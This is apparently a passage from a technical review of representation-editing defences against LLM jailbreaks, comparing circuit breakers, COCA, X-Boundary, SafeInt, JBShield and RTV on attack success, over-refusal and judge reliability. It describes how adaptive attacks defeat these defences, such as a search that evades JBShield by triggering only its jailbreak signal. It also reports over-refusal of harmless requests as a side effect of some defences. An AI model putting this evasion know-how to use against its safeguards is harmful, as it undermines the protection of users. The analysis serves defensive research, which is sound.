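Yang and colleagues describe their starting models as base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been trained as assistants. They also ran the same jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, which has had Meta's ordinary safety training. Its six ASRs average 14.8% (the paper prints 17.7%, which is the average without the set where the ASR was zero). So a chat model with none of these interventions did much better than the base model with LoFiT, ReFT or CAST. Part of the 40-odd per cent must reflect how little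 safety training the base models had received, and the comparison doesn't show how much these methods would add to a model that already refuses well. It also leaves out the untouched base model, so it doesn't show how far each method lowered the ASR.

ACE's low ASR means little because the model lost most of its abilities. Besides the 7.3% on GSM8K, it solved 7.8% and 5.3% of the problems in two coding tests, where the other methods solved 45% to 51%. A model that can't do school arithmetic will rarely produce usable instructions for anything. ACE edits harmful and harmless prompts alike, so damage to ordinary tasks is unsurprising. A lower level might have done less damage but would presumably have given less protection.

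RR is the only one of the five that combined a low average attack success rate with normal scores in mathematics. Almost all of its remaining failures were on CodeAttack, and without that set its average would be 1.5%. CodeAttack succeeded against RR 40% of the time, which is still a bad result, but it succeeded 68.5% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and between 41% and 76% of the time against four larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

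The likely reason is that, as *HARC* found, replies to CodeAttack have representations unlike those of ordinary harmful replies. If RR was trained only on ordinary harmful prose, its training did not target those representations. That would count against Zou and colleagues' claim that the representation behind a harmful output is independent of the attack. Adding harmful replies written as code to the training set might close this gap, but the developer would again have to anticipate forms of attack.

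### When the reply is gibberish

RR does not train the model to refuse, and the model often produces broken text instead. Yang and colleagues tested it on 2,000 adversarial prompts, and 780 of the replies (39%) were broken, with endlessly repeated tokens or malformed text. On the smaller sets, the share of broken replies was 14.5% for plain harmful requests, 35.9% for PAIR and 100% for SelfCipher. The 0% ASR on SelfCipher therefore reflects broken replies to all 200 prompts.

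Whether that is a success depends on how ASR is defined. Yang and colleagues define it in one place as the share of harmful prompts that get something other than a refusal, and in another as the share of replies that the judge classifies as unsafe. RR's ASR on SelfCipher would be about 100% by the first definition. They report 0%, so they must have used the second.

If the purpose of the defence is to withhold harmful text, it has worked when an attacker gets gibberish. Zou and colleagues take this view, and want RR to send harmful representations to either incoherent states or refusals. They were consistent when they measured over-refusal on ordinary requests, counting highly improbable text as a refusal along with the usual refusal phrases.

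For users who aren't attempting a jailbreak, gibberish is worse than a refusal. Someone whose harmless question is refused knows what happened and can rephrase it, but a string of word fragments looks like a software fault. A person asking about suicide or an overdose needs an answer that points to help, which gibberish can't do. Zou and colleagues suggest using a probe to stop such replies, and it could show a message instead, but then the probe has to work too.

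Tests should count refusals, broken replies and harmful replies separately, on both harmless and harmful prompts. A test that searches replies for stock phrases can overcount or undercount refusals. *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, a September 2026 study of steering, found that strong steering made Llama-3.1-8B repeat a single token, and warns that phrase-matching classifiers may count such output as refusal.

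The 39% is probably not a fixed property of methods like RR. *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety* (2025) introduced RepBend, a related training method, and found garbled replies to only 3 of 320 HarmBench prompts with Llama 3, but more with Mistral. The paper conjectures that a model with weaker safety training needs its representations bent further, which produces more garbled text. If that is right, the base models of Yang and colleagues were an unfavourable case for RR, because they had no prior tendency to refuse.

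### How far to trust the numbers

Most of these test sets are small. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) calculate in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that 75 successful attacks in 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval of 41.7% to 58.3%. PAIR succeeded on 4 of 64 prompts against RR, which by the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 2% to 15%. It succeeded on 3 of 64 against ACE, one fewer than against RR. For CodeAttack against RR, the interval is about 33% to 47%. Even if no attack succeeds in 200 prompts, the interval for the true success rate extends to 1.8%.

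The main result for LoFiT, ReFT and CAST still holds, because a jump from under 7% to over 40% is far too large to be sampling error. But the intervals apply only to new prompts of the same kind, such as further examples of PAIR. Results on these sets can't be used to estimate the ASR of an attack that isn't in them.

The judge's errors are harder to fix, because a larger test doesn't lower its error rate. Yang and colleagues used a single judge, Llama-Guard-3-8B. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 and three other judges on human-rated replies from four models. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, the judges were only slightly more accurate than chance.

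That result makes automatic judges look worse than they would on an ordinary test, because another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 rated replies as harmful. By the paper's counts, people agreed in only 1,437 cases. The sample therefore leaves out the plain refusals that make up most of an ordinary test and that judges handle easily. Judges did somewhat better in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), where Llama Guard agreed with people on 102 of 132 clear cases and GPT-4o on 103. That sample is also skewed, since it deliberately over-represents disagreements.

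When evaluating a defence, the direction of the judge's errors matters more than their number. *SARSteer* (2025), which proposes a steering defence for models that take audio input, found that its judge wrongly labelled 43 of 500 replies unsafe and 3 safe, which made the defence look worse than it was. The same may be true of RR, since Beyer and colleagues cite an earlier finding that judges raise more false alarms on models with circuit breakers than on ordinary ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* also suggests that garbled text may cause judges to make mistakes, but does not test this. The 2024 results are more reliable in this respect because Zou and colleagues checked the judge's verdicts by hand.

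False alarms affect some defences more than others, which makes rankings fragile. Beyer and colleagues ran two common judges on more than five million replies and found that the resulting ASRs differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% between models. Differences that large make the 1.5-point gap between ACE and RR meaningless, though the gap of over 30 points between RR and CAST is probably meaningful.

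Other weaknesses in the design of these tests tend to make the defence look stronger than it is. Some automated attacks have standard settings that fit some models better than others. Beyer and colleagues found that these settings were an especially poor fit for a circuit-breaker model, probably because its training data contained replies in the same format. An attack can therefore fail because nobody adjusted its settings. Small software choices also affect the results. In the same tests, GCG's success rate against one unmodified model ranged from 71% to 85% across reasonable configurations.

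Testers also usually check only one reply per prompt, and Yang and colleagues always took the most probable next token. Chat services choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can get different replies. If a prompt draws a harmful reply once in 50 tries on average, a test of one reply will almost certainly count as a success for the defence, but someone who sends the prompt 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one harmful reply.

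The two main comparisons used only small, old models, with between 7 and 8 billion parameters and release dates no later than 2024. A limited search found no 2026 test of these five interventions on a larger or more recent model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* still used Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B.

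## Training a model to separate harmful from harmless representations

In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, LoFiT and ReFT failed to block many of the jailbreaks. The harmful requests in their training data were all undisguised. Some researchers have therefore trained models to represent harmful text, disguised or not, less like harmless text.

This kind of separation is the opposite of erasure. In the four-prompt example, the harmful and harmless averages are 5 apart. Linear guardedness requires this distance to be zero, whereas training that increased it to 10 would make harmfulness easier to detect. The papers still often call their methods erasure, so a method may work for a different reason than its name suggests.

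### Naming the harm before refusing

For Concept Concentration (COCA), Yang and colleagues rewrite the responses to 10,000 unsafe requests in the training data. They replace the usual bare refusal with a response in which the model reasons about the request, names the concept behind it, checks whether that concept is harmful and then refuses. For the fraudulent e-mail in a bank's name, the model might work out that the message is meant to make customers hand over their details, name the concept as fraud, judge that writing the e-mail would cause harm and decline. They then apply existing methods, such as LoFiT and RR, using the rewritten data in place of the original.

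Yang and colleagues explain the method geometrically, saying that training should gather harmful representations into a linear subspace that a linear edit can remove. In the 2026 lay summary, they write that the reasoning "untangles and isolates unsafe concepts".

In the May 2025 version of the paper, COCA lowered LoFiT's average attack success rate on the six jailbreak sets from 44.9% to 10.4%. The abstract of the July 2026 revision repeats the general claims without figures. Yang and colleagues' project page gives rates for individual attacks on what appears to be the same Llama-3.1-8B model. Replacing ordinary refusals with COCA lowered LoFiT's rate from 71.8% to 17.1% on PAIR, from 47.0% to 5.5% on JailbreakChat, from 20.5% to 2.5% on SelfCipher and from 77% to 36% on CodeAttack.

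These are large gains, but LoFiT was a weak starting point. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with only Meta's ordinary safety training, averages 14.8% on the same six sets, mostly because of CodeAttack. On the other five sets, it averages about 4.1% and the COCA model about 5.3%, so COCA's advantage over ordinary safety training comes entirely from CodeAttack.

Yang and colleagues also ran that attack and PAIR with added guidance text. If the text encouraged a model to look for a harmful purpose, it was itself a defence, and comparisons on those two sets are fair only between models that received it.

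Representation rerouting (RR) had an average attack success rate of 7.8% with its usual data and 7.0% with COCA's, a difference well within sampling error. RR without COCA also had a lower attack success rate than LoFiT with it, although many of RR's replies were gibberish.

The results for over-refusal are more encouraging. On Qwen-2.5-7B, COCA cut LoFiT's jailbreak ASR from 40.0% to 16.8%, and the share of harmless questions that the model refused fell from 32.8% to 21.2%. If the model had merely become stricter, it would have refused more harmless questions, so it must have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

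It still refused about a fifth of the 250 XSTest questions, which are harmless but sound alarming. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured a 6.0% refusal rate on XSTest for the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-7B. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because Yang and colleagues counted refusals by searching replies for words associated with refusing. That method could miscount a reply that discusses harm and then answers the question.

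### What separation does without reasoning

COCA changes both the model's representations and the text of its replies, so its results can't show which change matters. Lu and colleagues' method, X-Boundary, trains the representations without requiring the model to write any reasoning.

Lu and colleagues' method extends representation rerouting (RR) and aims to correct its tendency to over-refuse. They plotted representations from layer 10 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct after several kinds of safety training, and found that those of harmless exchanges about sensitive subjects, such as what methamphetamine does to the body, were mixed in with those of harmful exchanges. A defence that disrupts the harmful representations will therefore also disrupt these "boundary-safe" ones.

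X-Boundary minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

L = c_e L_e + c_r L_r + c_s L_s

L_e is RR's loss for harmful text, which turns each representation away from its original direction, and L_r is RR's retain loss. The separation loss L_s is new:

L_s = ReLU(cos(h_new(x_refusal), h_old(x_boundary)))

Here x_refusal is a refusal of a harmful request, and x_boundary is a harmless question on a sensitive subject, paired with a helpful answer. The loss falls to zero once their representations are at right angles. Suppose the representation of x_refusal is (4, 3) and that of x_boundary is (5, 0), which puts them 37 degrees apart. One update with the step size from the earlier RR example moves the representation of x_refusal to (2.2, 5.4) and widens the angle to 68 degrees.

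The loss formula acts on refusals, although Lu and colleagues describe it as pushing harmful representations away from boundary-safe ones. They argue that the other two losses will turn most harmful representations into refusal representations, so moving the refusals should move the harmful text too. But neither loss requires that change. Any direction at right angles to the old one satisfies L_e, and L_r only penalises moving the representations of the retained text.

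L_r also works against the separation loss, because the retain set includes refusals. In the example, it pulls the refusal back towards (4, 3). With the settings for Llama-3, c_e and c_s fall from 10 to 4 over 180 steps while c_r rises from 0 to 6, so this pull gets more weight as training goes on. Lu and colleagues still measured a wider angle between refusals and boundary-safe exchanges after training, so some of the separation survives.

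The boundary-safe data consists of 500 prompts sampled from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, with answers from GPT-4o. The harmful data consists of RR's usual set plus harmful replies that ActorAttack had elicited from another model. ActorAttack is a multi-turn attack, which spreads a harmful request over several messages. Because the training data includes replies it elicited, it is closer to in-distribution in the tests below than the other two multi-turn attacks, RedQueen and Crescendo. The last column averages the refusal rates on four sets of harmless prompts, and all figures are percentages.

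| Model | Defence | ActorAttack | RedQueen | Crescendo | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 58.5 | 25.0 | 34.0 | 9.4 |
| | RR | 16.5 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 34.8 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.5 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 76.0 | 39.5 | 62.0 | 8.2 |
| | RR | 15.5 | 5.5 | 12.0 | 31.1 |
| | X-Boundary | 17.5 | 7.5 | 16.0 | 11.9 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 70.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 12.1 |
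| | RR | 15.0 | 11.5 | 12.0 | 45.6 |
| | X-Boundary | 16.0 | 13.5 | 14.0 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | None | 71.5 | 63.5 | 36.0 | 4.8 |
| | RR | 23.5 | 4.5 | 8.0 | 47.8 |
| | X-Boundary | 25.0 | 5.0 | 12.0 | 7.8 |

X-Boundary stops almost as many attacks as RR. Its ASR is equal to RR's in two of the twelve comparisons and higher in the other ten, by at most four points. But it reduces over-refusal by 19 to 40 points compared with RR. Scores in general knowledge, mathematics and coding hardly changed.

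Part of that improvement comes from the extra data. On Qwen2.5-7B, adding the boundary-safe exchanges to RR's retain set lowered over-refusal from 31% to 19%, and the separation loss lowered it further, to 12%. ActorAttack succeeded 15.5% of the time with or without the extra data, and 17.5% of the time when the separation loss was added as well. The pattern on Llama-3 was similar.

Mistral is an exception, as adding the separation loss reduced RedQueen's success rate from 30.0% with the extra data alone to 13.5%. Lu and colleagues also report that training on more boundary-safe data reduces over-refusal but lets more attacks succeed. The separation loss may therefore help against attacks indirectly, by allowing the developer to use more of this data without losing protection.

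Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, gave a different result. On a version of Llama-8B trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, RR barely reduced ActorAttack's success rate, from 83.5% to 77.5%, but X-Boundary reduced it to 34.0%. This could mean that separation matters more in such models. It could also mean that RR needed longer training, since Lu and colleagues found that on two ordinary chat models X-Boundary's training loss reached a chosen threshold 18% and 26% sooner. (The over-refusal figures for the reasoning models need checking. The paper prints the same four numbers for X-Boundary on two different models.)

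Lu and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the faster training. It gives an upper bound on how much two random samples of representations can differ if all the representations lie in a few tight clusters. But it doesn't prove that the separation loss creates tight clusters, or that tight clusters make training faster.

### Does the boundary or the reasoning explain COCA?

If separation mostly reduces over-refusal, COCA's large drop in ASR probably has another cause. This inference is indirect, because X-Boundary separates refusals from boundary-safe exchanges, whereas COCA is supposed to affect harmful requests in general, including jailbreaks. But the reasoning that the model writes is an obvious alternative explanation for the drop. Once the reply contains the word "fraud", attention carries it into every later vector. By the time the model refuses or complies, the preceding text includes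 a plain description of the harm, which makes the jailbreak much more like an in-distribution request.

A rough calculation turns this into a prediction. Suppose that the reasoning exposes a share p of the jailbreaks. LoFiT then handles those as well as it handles plain requests, where its ASR was 2.5%, and the rest succeed as often as before:

2.5p + 44.9(1 − p) = 10.4

This gives p ≈ 0.81. The same calculation for CodeAttack alone gives 0.55. The lower figure makes sense because *HARC* found that CodeAttack weakens the harm signal, which leaves the model with less information for identifying the harm. Anyone with the replies could test the prediction by counting how often the reasoning identifies the real harm.

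Yang and colleagues' comparison includes a baseline called SRG, which trains a model to reason about safety but does not try to concentrate harmful concepts. It averaged 17.1% on the jailbreak sets, four fifths of the way from LoFiT's 44.9% to COCA's 10.4%. The remaining 6.7 points might come from naming the concept, but SRG and COCA may differ in other ways that affect the result.

The most direct evidence on whether naming the specific concept matters comes from an ablation experiment in which Yang and colleagues replaced the concept in every unsafe example with one stock phrase, such as "violation of ethical guidelines". The attack success rate (ASR) rose on every jailbreak set, and they conclude that explicit reasoning about concepts is necessary.

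This result fits the reasoning explanation at least as well as the geometric one. A model can learn to write a stock phrase without working out what a request is for, and the phrase gives later tokens no information about the request. The geometric explanation arguably predicts the opposite result. If the aim is to gather all harm into a small linear subspace, giving every harmful request the same label should work better than labelling fraud and bomb-making differently.

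There is still something to be said for the geometric account. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying its final representation h by that token's weight vector. The log-odds of writing "fraud" instead of "cooking" are therefore

(w_fraud − w_cooking) · h

and this is a linear probe. A model that reliably names the right concept must have made those concepts linearly separable, at least in the last layer and at that point in the reply. But the same is true of ordinary refusal training. A model that reliably begins some replies with a refusal and others with an answer must have made the two cases linearly separable at the first token. Linear separability alone can't be what distinguishes COCA.

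Yang and colleagues also plot the representations of instructions at layer 16. Harmful and harmless prompts are easier to separate after COCA. Two-dimensional plots have their usual problems, and this one shows that the representations changed but not that the change stops the jailbreaks. It also shows a stronger harm signal, which is evidence against the idea that COCA erases the concept of harm.

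With COCA and LoFiT, the model avoids a harmful reply by identifying the harm and declining. No step erases harm from the representations, since LoFiT's offsets leave the average harmful and harmless representations as far apart as before. Running LEACE on the harm label afterwards, as the theory behind COCA would allow, would delete information that the model uses to name the harmful concept.

To distinguish between the two explanations, researchers could train two models on the same requests and the same words, with one model writing its reasoning before the refusal and the other writing it afterwards. Both would have to learn to identify the concept, so both should come to represent harm more linearly, which probes on new kinds of jailbreak could confirm. Only the first model could use its written reasoning to decide whether to refuse. If both models resisted jailbreaks equally well, the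 result would support the geometric explanation. If the second did about as badly as LoFiT with ordinary refusals, writing the reasoning first would account for most of COCA's gain.

### Moving jailbreaks to where the model refuses

SafeInt, like X-Boundary, needs no written reasoning, but it focuses on jailbreaks. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a model represents jailbreaks differently from other prompts. At every layer of four chat models, they trained a linear classifier to sort prompts into harmless instructions, plain harmful requests and jailbreaks made with the white-box attack GCG. From the 10th or 11th layer onward, the classifiers' accuracy on new prompts stayed above 95%. When they added jailbreaks from AutoDAN and DeepInception to the test, accuracy stayed above 90% in most layers of three models, but mainly in the middle layers of the fourth,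 Vicuna.

Wu and colleagues take the second result to mean that different attacks produce similar representations, but the test is too easy to establish that. The classifier had only three labels, and the harmless examples were ordinary instructions. A long fictional scenario resembles neither an ordinary instruction nor a blunt harmful request, so the classifier might label it a jailbreak because of its form. Including harmless role-plays in the test set would have shown whether this happened.

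The defence builds on the fact that a chat model already refuses most plain harmful requests. If an edit gives a jailbreak the same kind of representation as a plain harmful request, the later layers should refuse it too. SafeInt uses ReFT's formula for the edit and applies it at layer 12 to the last token of the prompt. The loss is

L = α Σ (L_cls + L_ct) + β L_recon

where the sum runs over a chosen set of later layers, and α and β are fixed weights.

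L_cls is calculated from the probability that the three-way classifier gives to "plain harmful request". It is the average negative logarithm of this probability over the edited jailbreaks, plus the same average over the edited plain harmful requests. A jailbreak with a probability of 0.08 has a loss of 2.5, and one with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.1.

The classifier's boundary may not match the model's own, so Wu and colleagues add a contrastive loss, L_ct. It falls as the edited jailbreak's representation becomes more similar to those of plain harmful requests, and rises with similarity to those of harmless prompts and unedited jailbreaks. The loss divides each cosine similarity by 0.1 and exponentiates the result, so a difference of 0.1 between two similarities becomes a ratio of about 2.7. The last term, L_recon, is the mean squared change to the representations of harmless prompts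 and plain harmful requests, which the edit should leave unchanged.

If this training succeeded completely, the classifier could no longer distinguish a jailbreak from a plain harmful request. SafeInt therefore erases the jailbreak's disguise but keeps the signal of harm, which the edit is meant to strengthen in disguised requests.

Wu and colleagues tested six attacks on Vicuna-7B, using 50 harmful requests with each. Training reduced the average attack success rate from 67.3% to 2.7%. On 50 requests from a different benchmark, the average fell from 57.0% to 3.0%. GCG was the only attack in the training data, but the success rates of two black-box attacks, PAIR and TAP, also fell on the first set, from 54% to 2% and from 84% to 8% respectively. Vicuna's score on MT-Bench fell slightly, from 5.21 to 5.09.

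All six attacks also failed completely against Llama-2 with SafeInt. This is less impressive because four of them had succeeded at most 10% of the time without it. A much simpler defence, which puts examples of refusals into the prompt, also stopped all six attacks, but it cut the MT-Bench score from 5.80 to 2.91. With SafeInt, the score was 5.82.

SafeInt's results on Vicuna look far better than the average ASR of 44.3% that Yang and colleagues found for ReFT, even though both methods edit representations with the same formula. The two tests used different starting models and different attacks, and SafeInt's included nothing like CodeAttack. The training also differed. Yang and colleagues trained ReFT to refuse plain requests, while Wu and colleagues trained SafeInt on one kind of jailbreak. The training data and objective probably matter more than the formula.

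The small test sets leave a good deal of uncertainty. When an attack fails on all 50 prompts, the 95% interval for its true success rate still extends to about 7%. Ablation results often depend on only a few prompts. Without the contrastive loss, for example, AutoDAN succeeded on 8% of prompts instead of 2%, a difference of three prompts. Removing L_recon had a clearer effect, lowering the MT-Bench score to 4.09.

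Wu and colleagues did not report over-refusal on harmless prompts that resemble jailbreaks, which is a more serious gap. Their two measures of usefulness score the quality of answers to general questions. SafeInt might also move the representations of harmless role-plays or questions about malware towards refusal, and RR's results on X-Boundary's tests show how large such a side effect can be.

Wu and colleagues also used GCG and AutoDAN to optimise prompts against Vicuna with SafeInt in place. GCG failed on all 100 requests, and AutoDAN succeeded on 3. This is a harder test than reusing existing prompts, but the researchers did not adapt either attack to the specific way SafeInt edits representations.

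### Choosing a concept's place in advance

Sparse Concept Anchoring does use separation to delete concepts, though in a much simpler setting than a chat model. In *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, Fraser and Wielopolski (2026) choose a direction for a concept before training. During training, one term in the loss pulls labelled examples of the concept towards that direction, and another pushes representations apart. They needed labels for fewer than 0.1% of examples per concept. The model arranges all other concepts by itself.

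Fraser and Wielopolski tested the method on autoencoders, networks that compress an input into a few numbers and then rebuild it. An article on the method, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, gives an example in which the inputs are colours and each representation has four coordinates. Training places red at (1, 0, 0, 0). A researcher can then suppress red by setting the first coordinate to zero while the network runs, and can easily undo the change. Fraser and Wielopolski also describe a permanent version that removes the weights belonging to that coordinate.

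Choosing the direction in advance avoids having to estimate it from a sample of prompts, as ordinary erasers do. It also makes some of the damage predictable. If the first coordinate represents red and the network represents orange as (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), deleting that coordinate removes 36% of orange's squared length, while a colour at right angles to red loses nothing. Fraser and Wielopolski report negligible effects on features at right angles to the deleted concept. Permanent removal eliminated the concept completely, and the errors in the rebuilt inputs came close to the theoretical limit.

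Harm would be much harder to anchor than red. People can label colours consistently, but they disagree about which requests are harmful, and with so few labels, a few wrong ones would matter more. Many harmless subjects would lie close to harm, as orange lies close to red. The developer would also have to anchor the hazardous content of answers without anchoring the harmfulness of requests, so that the model could still refuse harmful requests.

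## Tests by attackers who know the defence, and long conversations

A test against a fixed list of attacks gives only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve. Suppose there are n harmful requests, and let s_i(a) be 1 if prompt a draws a harmful reply to request i, and 0 otherwise. An attacker who can choose from a set A of prompts can reach a success rate of

(1/n) Σ_i max_{a∈A} s_i(a)

A fixed test replaces A with a short list L of known attacks. Because L is only part of A, the best prompt in L can't work better than the best prompt in A. If the judge labels replies correctly, the true attack success rate is therefore at least as high as the measured one.

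Published averages understate the danger further, because an attacker can try several attacks on each request and needs only one to work. In the 2024 test of circuit breakers on Llama-3, the four black-box attacks succeeded on 0.0%, 2.1%, 7.5% and 3.5% of requests, an average of 3.3%. Someone who tried all four on every request would have succeeded on at least 7.5% of requests, and on 13.1% if no two attacks worked on the same request.

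An adaptive attacker tailors the search of A to the defence. Even a determined search can miss the best prompt, so the result is still a lower bound, but usually a much higher one than a search that ignores the defence would give. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, conclude that no experiment can prove a defence robust. An experiment can at most show that researchers tried hard to break the defence and failed.

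### What the attacker can see

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. Black-box attackers see only text. Attackers at the middle level also see the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. White-box attackers have the full weights, as does anyone who downloads an open-weight model.

Access to output probabilities doesn't add any prompts to A, but it makes the search easier, because the attacker can see which of two identically worded refusals was closer to compliance. Access to the full weights also enlarges A, because the attacker can feed the model vectors that correspond to no text. Therefore, a 100% attack success rate with full weights doesn't imply the same rate for someone typing into a chat window.

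### Circuit breakers in 2024 and 2025

In the first outside test of circuit breakers, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Schwinn and Geisler used the strongest kind of access. They attacked the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens before the first layer. Zou and colleagues had run this kind of attack themselves. Schwinn and Geisler changed some of its settings, then also collected 20 replies to each request during the attack. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent.

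| Attack on input embeddings | Mistral with RR | Llama-3 with RR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test | 15.7 | 9.6 |
| Changed settings | 57.2 | 51.7 |
| Changed settings and 20 replies | 100 | 100 |

The changed settings needed no extra computing, so the original attack must have been poorly tuned. The rest of the increase came from giving the attacker more than one chance to get a harmful reply. Judge errors probably don't explain the result. Schwinn and Geisler found one mistake when they checked 20 replies labelled harmful, and three among 20 labelled harmless.

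The same attack also succeeded on every request against three models without circuit breakers. Circuit breakers therefore gave no measurable protection at this level of access. Schwinn and Geisler call embedding attacks "unrealistically strong" for testing closed models, whose users can send only text. They consider the result relevant mainly to open-weight models.

A year later, Nasr and colleagues got past circuit breakers with ordinary text, reaching an ASR of 100% on HarmBench. They tested 12 defences in total and reached an ASR above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Ten of the 12 defend against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as an e-mail, and the other two target jailbreaks. Circuit breakers are the only one of the 12 built on changing representations.

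The attacker in that test was another language model, which had no safety training and improved with practice. It was given the methods section of the circuit-breaker paper. For each request, it had 32 sessions of five tries, or 160 tries in all. The scoring used the defended model's output probabilities, so the attacker apparently had the middle level of access. Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand. The 100% success rate counts any success within the 160 tries, so it doesn't show how many tries a typical request needed.

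Their explanation for the failure is less convincing. They group circuit breakers with defences that train a model on known attacks, and argue that such training doesn't carry over to new ones. But to avoid this problem, Zou and colleagues trained on harmful requests and replies, without any of the attacks they tested. The attacker may have found harmful replies whose representations RR had never rerouted, or the model may have produced harmful text from rerouted states. Success rates alone can't distinguish the two.

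### JBShield's two signals

Other defences monitor representations and intervene only when they detect a jailbreak. *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) looks for two signals. The toxic signal lies along the direction in which harmful prompts differ from harmless ones. The jailbreak signal lies along the direction in which jailbreaks differ from plain harmful requests, and Zhang and colleagues take it to represent whatever pushes the model to comply. They estimate each direction from 30 prompts of each kind, using the last token's representation at a layer where the two groups being compared differ strongly.

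For a new prompt, JBShield subtracts the average harmless representation from the prompt's representation and measures the cosine similarity of the result with the toxic direction. It does the same with the average harmful representation and the jailbreak direction. It flags the prompt only if both similarities pass their thresholds. A plain harmful request should trigger only the toxic signal, and the model's own training should make it refuse. The user should still get an answer to a harmless role-play, which might trigger only the jailbreak signal.

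The second half of that reasoning held for only some models. Zhang and colleagues replaced the harmful content in 850 jailbreaks with something harmless. The toxic signal was wrongly active for 57 of the altered prompts in Llama-3-8B and 692 in Mistral-7B.

When JBShield flags a prompt, it adds the toxic direction to the model's representations and subtracts the jailbreak direction. This additive steering amplifies the harm signal instead of erasing it. Across nine attacks and five models, JBShield reduced the average attack success rate from 61% to 2%.

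Zhang and colleagues also ran three adaptive attacks of their own, with 50 prompts for each model. All three failed completely against Llama-3-8B, and the highest rate on any model was 18%. (The text of the paper gives an average of 0.4% for one of these attacks, but the five values in its table average 3.6%.)

### Defeating one signal out of two

Requiring both signals to be active creates a weakness, which the four-prompt example can illustrate. In that example, the harmless average was (2, 0), the harmful average was (5, 4) and the harmfulness direction was (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the jailbreak direction is (0.8, −0.6) and both thresholds are 0.5.

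| Jailbreak at | Toxic similarity | Jailbreak similarity | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (9, 1) | 0.71 | 1.00 | Yes |
| (9, −4) | 0.12 | 0.89 | No |

The second prompt lies far from both averages and its jailbreak signal is strong, but it passes because its toxic signal is weak.

*Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found the same pattern in Llama-3-8B. Its attacker had the model's full weights, knew JBShield's directions and thresholds, and could take up to 600 search steps per request. The search produced a usable prompt for 88 of 100 HarmBench requests. All 88 prompts activated the jailbreak signal but none activated the toxic signal, so JBShield flagged none of them. The model gave a harmful reply to 53.4% of these prompts, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 0% under their own adaptive attacks.

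That is 47 successes in 100 requests. Derya and Sunar present the attack as an improvement on a simpler one, which also succeeded on 47 requests (50.0% of the 94 usable prompts it produced). When they tested JBShield's steering as well, the ASR was 30.7%. After they recalibrated JBShield with 10 to 50 prompts of each kind, the ASR against the detector still ranged from 43.6% to 64.1%.

### Checking consistency across layers

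The attack produced a pattern across layers that JBShield doesn't check for. In Llama-3-8B, ordinary harmful and harmless prompts tend to stay on their own sides of the refusal direction from layer to layer. The attack prompts lay between the two groups at layer 18 but had moved towards the harmful group by layer 32.

Derya and Sunar's replacement, Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV), looks for this inconsistency. It measures a prompt's cosine similarity with the refusal direction at three layers and at each of the last five tokens. These 15 numbers form a list f, which RTV compares with the average list μ for a group of ordinary prompts:

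d = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ))

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each of the 15 numbers varies and how they vary together. The Mahalanobis distance, d, is large for combinations that are rare in the group. Suppose that the similarities at two layers each have a standard deviation of 0.1, and that their correlation is 0.9. A prompt 0.1 above average at both layers has a distance of 1.0. A prompt 0.1 above average at one layer and 0.1 below at the other has a distance of 4.5, although neither number is unusual by itself.

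RTV calculates d for the harmless group and the harmful group, and flags a prompt that is far from both. It lets plain harmful requests through because it relies on the model to refuse them. RTV reads representations without erasing anything. It depends on the refusal direction, so an eraser that deleted this direction would disable RTV.

RTV caught all 164 prompts from the attack on JBShield when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, and 133 when the limit was 1%. Derya and Sunar then designed two attacks against RTV itself, again giving the attacker the full weights, knowledge of the defence and 600 steps per request. One attack succeeded on 4 of 100 requests and the other on 7. The 95% confidence interval for the second attack's success rate is about 3% to 14%.

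Derya and Sunar attribute the low rate to a conflict between the attacker's aims. To make the model comply, the attacker must move its representation away from refusal, but this also makes the 15 numbers look less like those of a harmless prompt. They infer that a few requests are easy to attack and the rest are resistant, because successful searches in the stronger attack took 181 steps on average, well short of the 600-step limit. A longer search might still find more successes. If successes came at a slow, steady rate, those found within 600 steps would take about 300 on average, and seven cases are too few to rule this out.

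Attackers who know nothing about RTV could also exceed the 7%. RTV detected 58% of prompts from PAIR, which needs only text access, while JBShield detected 77%. On AutoDAN prompts, RTV detected 72% and JBShield 97%. The model may have refused some of the prompts that RTV missed, but jailbreaks written in fluent language can evidently resemble harmless prompts closely enough to avoid detection.

Only Derya and Sunar, who developed RTV, have tested it against adaptive attacks, and only on Llama-3-8B. Zhang and colleagues were likewise testing their own defence when they reported 0% for JBShield on that model. Derya and Sunar's tests also leave out attackers who can alter the input embeddings. They cite earlier work in which such attackers evaded detectors that applied Mahalanobis distance to raw representations, and they leave open whether RTV would do better.

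### How a conversation changes the representations

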